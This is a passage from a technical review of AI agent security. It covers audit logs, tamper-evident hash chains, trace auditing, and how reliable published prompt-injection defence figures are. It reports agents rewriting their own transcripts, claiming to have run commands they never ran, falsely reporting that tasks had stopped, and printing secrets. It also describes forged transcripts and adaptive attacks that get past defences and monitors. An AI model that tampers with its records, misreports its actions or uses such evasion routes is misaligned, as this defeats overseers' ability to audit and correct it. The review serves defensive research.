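OpenAI changed the Codex reviewer in October 2026 so that it attributes summaries to the agent. Before the change, the reviewer approved 5 of 33 harmful calls when a falsified summary listed a payment as the user's pending request, and afterwards it approved none. Anthropic's reviewer also relies on the user's messages, but Fei and colleagues did not test whether it treats a summary as one of them. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives, neither OpenAI's change nor the tagged messages can establish whether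 the notice is genuine, so someone would have to authenticate it.

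## Audit records of what an agent did

If an agent pays the rent to the wrong account because of a forged notice, the user has to find out where the account number came from and who approved the payment. An audit record helps only if it contains this information and nobody has altered it since.

### What a record contains

Jing lists the fields that compliance guidance asks for, and Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a similar but longer list. An invented record of the rent payment could look like this:

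| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and who authorised it | The assistant, for Maria, under approval 212, used once | Whether anyone agreed to the payment |
| Tool call and arguments | Transfer 900 euros to the account ending 4417 | Exactly what ran |
| Data it drew on | Account number from an emailed notice, untrusted | Where the mistake began |
| Policy verdict | Sent for approval under rule 8, then allowed | Whether a rule or a person let it through |
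| Result | Accepted by the bank | Whether the money moved |
| Time | 14:02:31, from the harness's clock | The order of events |

Many existing logs lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recordings of agents' runs through an automatic monitor. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. It caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

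Audit records often don't show who acted, either. An agent normally works under its user's account, so the bank's log would attribute the payment to Maria. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports this problem in most of the organisations it studied. A record can also attribute a decision to someone who didn't make one. Jing's system avoids this by treating an unanswered approval request as refused and attributing the refusal to no individual.

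Each approval needs a count of how many times it has been used. An agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash may receive a new single-use permission each time, so one "yes" from the user can lead to several payments.

The harness should supply the result and time of each action, because the model is unreliable on both. Li and colleagues note that an agent can claim to have run a command that it never ran. In their tests, three coding agents also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. The timestamps in their transcripts were still correct because the harness took them from the system clock.

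### The transcript and the kernel's trace

Most agents already save a transcript of their messages so that a session can resume later. According to Pirch and colleagues, it typically includes the model's intermediate reasoning as well as the messages and tool calls. An investigator can therefore read what the user asked for and what the model wrote before it chose an account. The reasoning is useful evidence but not proof, since a model may misreport why it acted.

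A more serious weakness is that the agent can often change the transcript. An operating system's kernel keeps its audit trail out of reach of the programs it records, but a coding agent's transcript is stored in files that the agent's own tools can modify. Li and colleagues tested this on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With approval prompts switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts. Gemini CLI did not, but only because a filter on shell commands happened to block the attempt.

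Li and colleagues also put a forged record into saved sessions and resumed them. All three products loaded the forgery as a message from the user in each of their eight runs. A false transcript can therefore mislead the agent as well as the investigator, since the agent may act on a request that the user never made. The damage is limited because a resumed session does not inherit the earlier session's permission mode. The forger also needs write access to the user's files, and the experiment did not measure how often an attacker would get it. The verdicts of Codex's automatic reviewer have the same weakness as the transcript, because Codex stores them in a file that the agent can write to.

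The operating system can keep a separate record. On Linux, one way is eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each eBPF program before accepting it, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting, opening a file or connecting to another machine. The eBPF program records the process, the file or address, and the time. An agent running under an ordinary account normally cannot change this tracing or switch it off, because that requires administrator rights.

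A kernel trace can reveal errors in an agent's transcript. When Li and colleagues had Claude Code stop a background task, its tool reported success in all five runs while the process kept running. A reader of the transcript would think the task had ended, but a trace of running processes would show that it had not.

The trace does not record intent. For the rent payment, it would show that the agent's process opened a file and then contacted the bank, but not that Maria had asked for the rent to be paid. A basic trace would also omit the amount and the account, because the connection is encrypted.

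| What an investigator wants to know | Transcript | Kernel trace |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | Yes | No |
| Which tool the model called, with which arguments | Yes | Only the effects on this machine |
| What a program did after the agent started it | Only what the program printed | Yes |
| What happened inside an online service | The request and the reply | Usually only that a connection took place |
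| Whether the agent could have altered the record | Often | Not without administrator rights |

The two records complement each other, but someone has to match them, for example by process number and time. The kernel trace is also much longer. AgentSentinel, the system by Hu and colleagues that reviews operations before they run, paused about 83 operations per task with one model, counting only those its settings classed as sensitive. Its reviewing model did much worse without the system trace, and an investigator with only the conversation and the tool calls would lack that information too.

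### Logs that reveal tampering

Li and colleagues want an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent. Append-only means that programs can add records but cannot change or delete them. This protects the log from the agent, but not from someone who controls the storage. Designers therefore often link the records in a hash chain, in which each record carries a digest calculated from its own contents and the digest before it:

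*h*ₙ = H(*record*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that calculates the digest. Suppose a log has 100 records and someone changes the account number in the fifth. The fifth digest no longer matches, and neither does any later one, because each depends on the one before. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate all the digests from the fifth to the hundredth.

A forger who controls the whole log can do that, so some systems also sign each record with a secret key, which works only if the forger can't get the key. Signatures don't reveal whether records have been deleted from the end of the log, because the shorter chain is still valid. Storing the latest digest somewhere else makes these deletions detectable. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can publish such digests on a public ledger. In tests with synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records.

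*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines a signed, hash-chained log with a gate on tool calls. The system connects to 14 agent frameworks. It intercepts each call, searches the arguments for 22 suspicious patterns and checks them against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. The log records every decision and includes the arguments even of calls that never ran.

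Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' tests. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. All six were database queries with an "or" condition. The attacks used documented techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. These results cover only the gate. The researchers report no test in which anyone tried to alter the log, so its integrity is supported only by its design.

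Aegis does not cover calls made outside the client software it has modified. An agent that found another route to the same database would leave no record, and the log's hash chain would still pass verification. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the stored records, but not that the log is complete or that the records were accurate when the system wrote them.

### Records that go missing

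A log can also lose records without any attacker. Jing's system records the decision on each action, its execution, its result and its closure in one shared file. When actions ran one after another, the log was complete. Jing then had several processes write at the same time:

| Processes writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
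| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The system gave no warning of the losses. Another 12 lines were damaged. The software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so Jing recommends a separate check to count them.

The fix makes each process wait for exclusive access, write its record in one piece and force it onto the disk. Jing repeated the test five times at each level and lost no records, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. This would hardly slow a single agent, since a model usually takes far longer to choose an action than a computer takes to save a line of text, but hundreds of agents writing to one file could end up waiting for each other. A hash chain similarly limits concurrent writing, because a process cannot calculate the next digest until the previous record is final.

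Long logs can slow down the agent as well as the investigator. Before running an action, Jing's gate searches the log to check that the approval is genuine and unused. In a 50,000-line log, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds because the software read the whole file. Reading backwards from the end reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds. Looking up the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, down from 676.

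Designers also have to decide whether the harness should carry on when it cannot write to the log, for instance because the disk is full. Carrying on leaves a gap in the log, while stopping lets a storage fault block legitimate work. Jing's system is meant to stop. The 32 faults in the benchmark included an unwritable log, and the system refused to act in 87.5% of the 32, but Jing does not give a separate figure for the log.

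### Choosing which actions to inspect

Even a complete log is of little use unless someone reads it, and a busy agent produces more records than people can check. A language model can read them, but having it examine every action is expensive. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (October 2026), Zhang, Yang and Xu use simple rules to select actions for a model to inspect. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing a certain pattern. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. For each selected action, the model reads the recent part of the log and judges whether the action is harmful.

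Zhang and colleagues started with one rule that selected every action that could change something or send information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which also served as the auditor, then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms.

The method can stop an action before it runs, but the main test used stored recordings of agents doing office work. The test included 149 runs, 81 harmful and 68 safe, from tasks not used for tuning.

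| What the auditor inspected | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Inspections per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut token use by 69% and missed seven more harmful runs overall. They also reduced false alarms from eight safe runs to four, although such small numbers are unreliable. The tuned system flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in another set of recordings, which was used to check it before the final test.

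The detection rates are less reliable than they appear because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by the safety filters of the auditing model's provider as detections. The filters mostly refused requests containing malicious recordings. In one case, a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" triggered the filter. Refusals account for 14 of the 59 detections with the tuned rules. Without them, the detection rate there would be at least 55.6%, and the rate when the model inspects everything would be at least 64.2%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is reasonable in practice, but whoever responds to it gets no explanation of what went wrong.

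False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where harmful runs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful. At the rates in the table, using the tuned rules would detect about 73 of them and raise almost 600 false alarms. Inspecting every action would detect about 81 and raise almost 1,200 false alarms. People would have to sort through these alarms, and the token counts do not include their time.

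Some misses came from gaps in the records. The recordings identified browser clicks by the element's number on the page, without the button's text, so the rules could not distinguish what the agent had clicked and failed to select two harmful runs. The auditor also receives web pages and command output that have been shortened to save tokens, which could remove the planted text that explains an agent's behaviour.

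### Tracing a long task back to its cause

In a long task, the harmful action may come many steps after the mistake that caused it. Shah and Kathrotia (November 2026) give an example in which an agent reads a web page containing planted text. The page is so long that the harness summarises the conversation, and the summary omits a restriction the user had set. The agent saves part of the page to its memory, and in a later session it acts on that memory and does something the user had forbidden. A log of tool calls would include the forbidden action, but not that the restriction was lost or where the memory came from.

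They therefore record every transfer of information within the harness as well as the agent's actions. The eight kinds of transfer include reading a tool's result, summarising the conversation, saving a memory and handing work to another agent. Each record lists the data that went in and came out, with labels for trust and secrecy, so an investigator can trace an action back through the transfers that led to it. Fixed checks find most problems, for instance by comparing account numbers before and after a summary, but a model has to check whether a reworded summary still contains the user's restrictions.

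The test used 240 runs, half of them with a deliberate fault from one of six groups.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, fixed and model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

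Shah and Kathrotia designed the log and chose the faults, and each fault occurs at a transfer that the log records. The 98.3% (118 of 120) therefore shows that the log works as intended on the failures they anticipated. The poor result for tool calls alone also depends on their choice of faults, since most involved summaries, memories or approvals. That result would have been better on a test of plainly forbidden commands.

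Removing fields from the records helps show what each contributes. The correct step was identifiable in only 48.3% of faulty runs without the links between data and their sources, in 65.0% without the approvals and the identifiers needed to check a restored session, and in 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a summary. The source of the data was the most valuable of these fields, and standard traces do not include its trust or secrecy labels.

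An agent could still act through a channel that the harness does not record, or an attacker could flood the log with events. Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open. They also assume that the harness is sound and that the operator does not rewrite the store.

### Completeness, privacy and expense

The records are quick to write and small. In the same tests, seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to write and check, and the eighth, summaries, took 81.6. These times exclude the checks that need a model. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. They are small because they hold digests and labels and refer to the full text elsewhere.

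Screenshots are far larger. An agent that operates a screen can produce hundreds of megabytes or more during a thousand transfers, and the harness cannot recreate a screenshot it didn't save, because the display has changed. Cropping the images or storing only the differences between them saves space but may discard something the investigator needs.

Reading the records takes much more compute than writing them. Even with the tuned rules, the auditor that Zhang and colleagues tested used 14,600 tokens per run. An operator could reasonably record everything and have a model inspect only part of it, since the operator can inspect more of the log later but can't recover what was never recorded.

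Privacy is a stronger reason to record less. Pirch and colleagues warn that an agent's messages may contain sensitive data that nobody meant to display. In the tests by Li and colleagues, text from the web remained in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs, and deleting one of the agent's notes left a copy in the transcript. When asked to read a secret held by another program, Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code in four of five, while Gemini CLI masked it every time. A complete transcript would preserve whatever the agent printed, giving attackers a reason to steal the log.

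Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the main log with keyed hashes, which are digests that nobody can calculate without a secret key. A thief who guesses an account number therefore cannot test the guess against the log. An investigator can still see that two payments used the same account. But judging whether a summary dropped one of the user's restrictions requires the full text, so that text goes into a separate store with encryption or restricted access.

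It is harder to decide how long to keep the text. If an agent saves a memory from a conversation, Shah and Kathrotia want the relevant messages kept for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise nobody could trace a later action to its source. But a user who deletes an old conversation would reasonably expect its messages to be gone. Deleting the memory together with the conversation would respect that wish, but the agent would remember less.

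The responsible person's name can be protected in a similar way. Shah and Kathrotia mention a national system that links every agent to a verified legal owner but splits the information between two public agencies. Identifying the owner requires a separate legal order for each agency.

### Practice and the law

Many organisations do not yet have complete records of their agents' actions. The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, of whom 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The respondents came from ten markets, and 24% said that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action in the past year (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

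Illumio sells security products, so it benefits from findings that show a lack of control. But the 49% could also be too high, because it is based on respondents' beliefs about their own systems. The log could lose a third of its records, but the results didn't suggest this until Jing ran several writers at once.

Some organisations rely on the log when other controls fail. In another 2026 survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, 24% of respondents said an action beyond an agent's permitted scope must be logged, and 38% said it needs human approval. Only 11% block such actions automatically.

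The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the obligations for these systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk uses include recruitment, so the logging requirement would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays a household's rent.

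## How far the reported figures can be trusted and compared

Because a log only shows what an agent has already done, anyone deciding whether to deploy one has to rely on published figures for attack success and task utility. Most of those figures come from tests using attacks that existed before the defence did. Such tests don't measure how well the defence resists a real attacker, who can study it first or keep trying until something works.

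### Attacks tailored to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. On AgentDojo, two of the defences had limited the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but tailored attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

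The twelve defenses included prompts that remind the model of its task or mark untrusted text, training on known attacks, filters that look for malicious text, and detectors that check whether the model still gives an answer the defender knows in advance. Some guard against indirect prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. None restricts which tool calls may run, so the results don't carry over directly to Progent, CaMeL or FIDES.

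The results don't rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely followed each defence's original evaluation. They also gave the attackers generous computing power, since they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing power it would take.

Attackers can succeed by trying repeatedly, without much tailoring. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work. Indirect prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%, so some targets probably resisted every attempt. Even so, an operator who read only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker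 who keeps trying.

A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. *AgentDyn* uses slightly older models for its main results because many newer ones have probably been trained on the most common fixed attack and resist it without a defence.

### Two retests of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent in June 2026. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and an adaptive one aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three suites, paired them with every attacker goal and ran the whole test three times. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both ran the agent and wrote the rules.

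| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under standard attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, and the researchers suspect that wording aimed at the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to comply with the attack. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They tried only one adaptive attack on one weak model, and they did not test an attack that used only tools the rules already allowed. The results varied little between the three runs, but every run used the same 24 user tasks, so this consistency doesn't show that the results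 would hold for other tasks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools for agents based on this kind of check.

Progent's worst results were on the workspace tasks. No attack succeeded there even without a defence, yet the agent completed only half as many tasks with Progent as without it. Those zero attack success rates also lower every average. Across banking and Slack alone, the standard attack's success rate fell from about 39% to 6% with Progent. The protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

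Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a broader test with ten defences and five models. Their software has six rounds per target to revise its attacks based on which earlier ones succeeded, without being told which defence is in place. They excluded AgentDojo's workspace suite because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in about half of its cases. The remaining suites contain 57 user tasks and 389 pairs of user task and attacker goal.

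The next table gives results for two of the models. PIGuard filters out suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. DRIFT plans the tool calls from the user's request and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value in it, such as a recipient, came from untrusted content.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini: utility with no attack | GPT-4o mini: attack success, fixed → adaptive | GPT-5.4 mini: utility with no attack | GPT-5.4 mini: attack success, fixed → adaptive |
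|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% → 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% → 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% → 28.0% | 47.4% | 0% → 5.1% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% → 1.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% → 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% → 0% | 52.6% | 1.8% → 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% → 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% → 1.8% |

Fixed tests can mislead, most clearly in the case of PIGuard, which stopped every fixed attack on both models but failed to stop more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate much less against the defences that restrict actions. Ma and colleagues found the strongest protection in CaMeL and ROPE, which limit where the values in a tool call may come from. Four of these researchers also designed ROPE, so its results need an independent test.

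The adaptive figures understate what an attacker could achieve. The software had to write new attacks and could not reuse the fixed ones, so some of its rates are lower than theirs. A real attacker would use whichever worked better. To save money, Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper model in the supporting role, then tested them with GPT-4o in that role. Attacks developed against the system being tested would probably succeed more often.

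### What a deterministic check guarantees

Progent, CaMeL and FIDES all use ordinary software to make the final decision on a tool call. This check is deterministic, so the same call, rules and labels always produce the same decision. If the rules allow payments only to the landlord's account, the check blocks a misled agent's payments to anyone else, however often it tries. This is an advantage over a filter or a reviewing model, which may allow such a payment after repeated attempts.

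The guarantee depends on the rules and labels being correct. Systems that label data usually mark whatever the user types as trusted, so if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text, that text is labeled as trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

Progent guarantees that permissions can only shrink between approvals (monotonic confinement), but the protection this gives also depends on the approver. Shi and colleagues measured their headline attack success rate of 1.0% with Progent set to accept every expansion of the rules automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee did not contribute to that figure. The rate was 2.5% with the initial rules and no updates, and 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. However, that person was taking part in a security test and may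 have been more attentive than an ordinary user.

Correct rules can also fail if a tool is compromised, because Progent checks a tool's name and arguments but not what the tool does with them. If an attacker has altered the payment tool, Progent may approve the right amount for the right account while the tool sends the money elsewhere. Progent can run as a proxy that needs no changes to the agent, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent.

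Access rules may also allow harmful actions. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has changed the account number, the check may approve the payment every time.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues tested such cases in their February 2026 survey. They first classified 41 published defences by design and judged that 34 could not, on their own, handle tasks where the agent must learn what to do from its surroundings. Some of the 34 could do so with a person's help. The seven they judged able to handle these tasks on their own include FIDES, DRIFT and Progent.

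They then built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task. The agent must use a particular tool next, copy a value from a document into a tool call, choose between two actions based on what it finds, calculate something before acting, or follow instructions in a file the user has pointed to. They ran eight defences on it with GPT-4o mini.

Progent cut attack success almost to zero when the attacker needed an unauthorised tool or tried to abuse the instructions in the file. It made little difference when the attacker changed a value, a condition or the input to a calculation, because the rules allowed the resulting call. Progent's utility with no attack fell below 30%, even though it was included among the seven because of its design. None of the eight defences combined trustworthy protection with high utility and low delay.

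AgentPI also reports a misleadingly good speed for Progent. Tasks took 79% as long with Progent as with no defence, because Progent often refused early, which ended the run.

*AgentDyn* tests longer tasks of this kind. It has 60 user tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, which form 560 pairs with the attacker's goals. A task takes seven steps on average, and the agent has 33 tools. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way. Every task also requires it to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first, so a defence that ignores all instructions in outside text will fail.

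The losses were far larger than on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 32 of the 60 tasks undefended, 18 with DRIFT, 4 with Progent and none with CaMeL. Progent assigned permissions poorly across so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly every useful action. CaMeL could not change its program partway through a task. Its attack success rate of zero means little because it completed no tasks.

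Those results do not fully show how security affects task completion, for two reasons. First, the agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish without asking. With a person available, some of the lost tasks might have succeeded. Second, the loss depends on the design and the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Progent's agent completed 15 tasks. When Ma and colleagues ran ROPE on the same benchmark with GPT-4o mini, utility fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%, while the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 51.1% to 2.1% and that of adaptive attacks was 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%.

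These tasks matter more if they are common, but researchers disagree even on how many AgentDojo contains. According to *AgentDyn*, 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning. The percentages that Costa and colleagues give for FIDES imply that about 20 depend on data. Ma and colleagues use a narrower category, tasks in which the user leaves the action itself open, and find 4 among the 57 they used.

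Those open tasks are also the most vulnerable to attack. With GPT-4o mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of the pairs in which the user left the action open and 43.3% of those in which the request specified everything. Ma and colleagues report that Progent held attack success to 11% or less for every kind of task. That is true of the three models in their main results, but not of a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With that model, adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent in 5 of the 24 pairs with an open action (21%), up from 1 with fixed attacks.

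### The main results side by side

The table lists results for the systems that limit an agent's actions. Each cell with an arrow gives the figure without the defence, then with it. All the results are for fixed attacks.

| System and tester | Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success | Task utility | Approvals assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, first version, Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 41.2% → 2.2% | 79.4% → 76.3%, no attack | None; rule changes took effect automatically |
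| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | AgentDojo, part of three suites | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack | None; the rules could expand |
| Progent, *AgentDyn* | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7%, no attack | None; agents told not to ask |
| CSAgent, Gong and colleagues | AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V3 | 47.2% → 2.0% | 53.8% → 35.5%, under attack | None; a failed check ended the task |
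| CaMeL, Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo without workspace | GPT-4o mini | 58.6% → 0% | 66.7% → 26.3%, no attack | None reported |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 152 successful attacks → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0%, no attack | None |
| Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues | WASP, GitLab tasks | Four OpenAI models | 14.6–29.2% → 0%, including unfinished attacks | 62.5–72.9% → 72.9–85.4% | 2.9–3.7 per task → 0 |
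| Policy gate and sandbox, Jing | Jing's own | None; a set list of actions | 98.3% → 7.7%, partly modelled | 0% → 11.1% of legitimate tasks refused | A request for approval counted as permission |

The rows should not be ranked directly, because even two that look alike can measure different things. Progent's first row and the FIDES row use the same benchmark and model, and Progent's agent completed 76.3% of tasks while FIDES's completed 50.0%. But Progent's rules changed automatically, as if a user had agreed to every change, while FIDES refused any call that failed its policy. With unlimited approvals, FIDES completed 56.3% in the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, so approvals explain part of the gap.

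Much of the rest comes from GPT-4o's trouble with FIDES's variables and from FIDES's stricter policies for acting on untrusted text. An operator's choice between the two systems therefore also determines which attacks are stopped.

Progent's two AgentDojo rows differ on whether it reduces utility, but the first row gives utility with no attack and the second gives it under attack. The results also differ when both are measured under attack. Shi and colleagues found that Progent raised utility from 53.4% to 61.2%, while Narisetty and colleagues found that it lowered utility from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues used a much weaker model to run the agent and write the rules, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

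The two tests also calculate their averages differently. Shi and colleagues count every pair equally, while Narisetty and colleagues give each suite the same weight. Weighting the suites equally in Shi and colleagues' test would raise its undefended attack success rate from 41.2% to 45.8% without changing the result of any run.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, but how the defenses rank can still depend on the model. In the tests by Ma and colleagues with GPT-4o mini, CaMeL stopped every attack and completed 15 of the 57 user tasks, while Progent let through 30 of the 389 adaptive attacks and completed 36 tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, CaMeL let through seven attacks and completed 30 tasks, while Progent let through six and completed 42.
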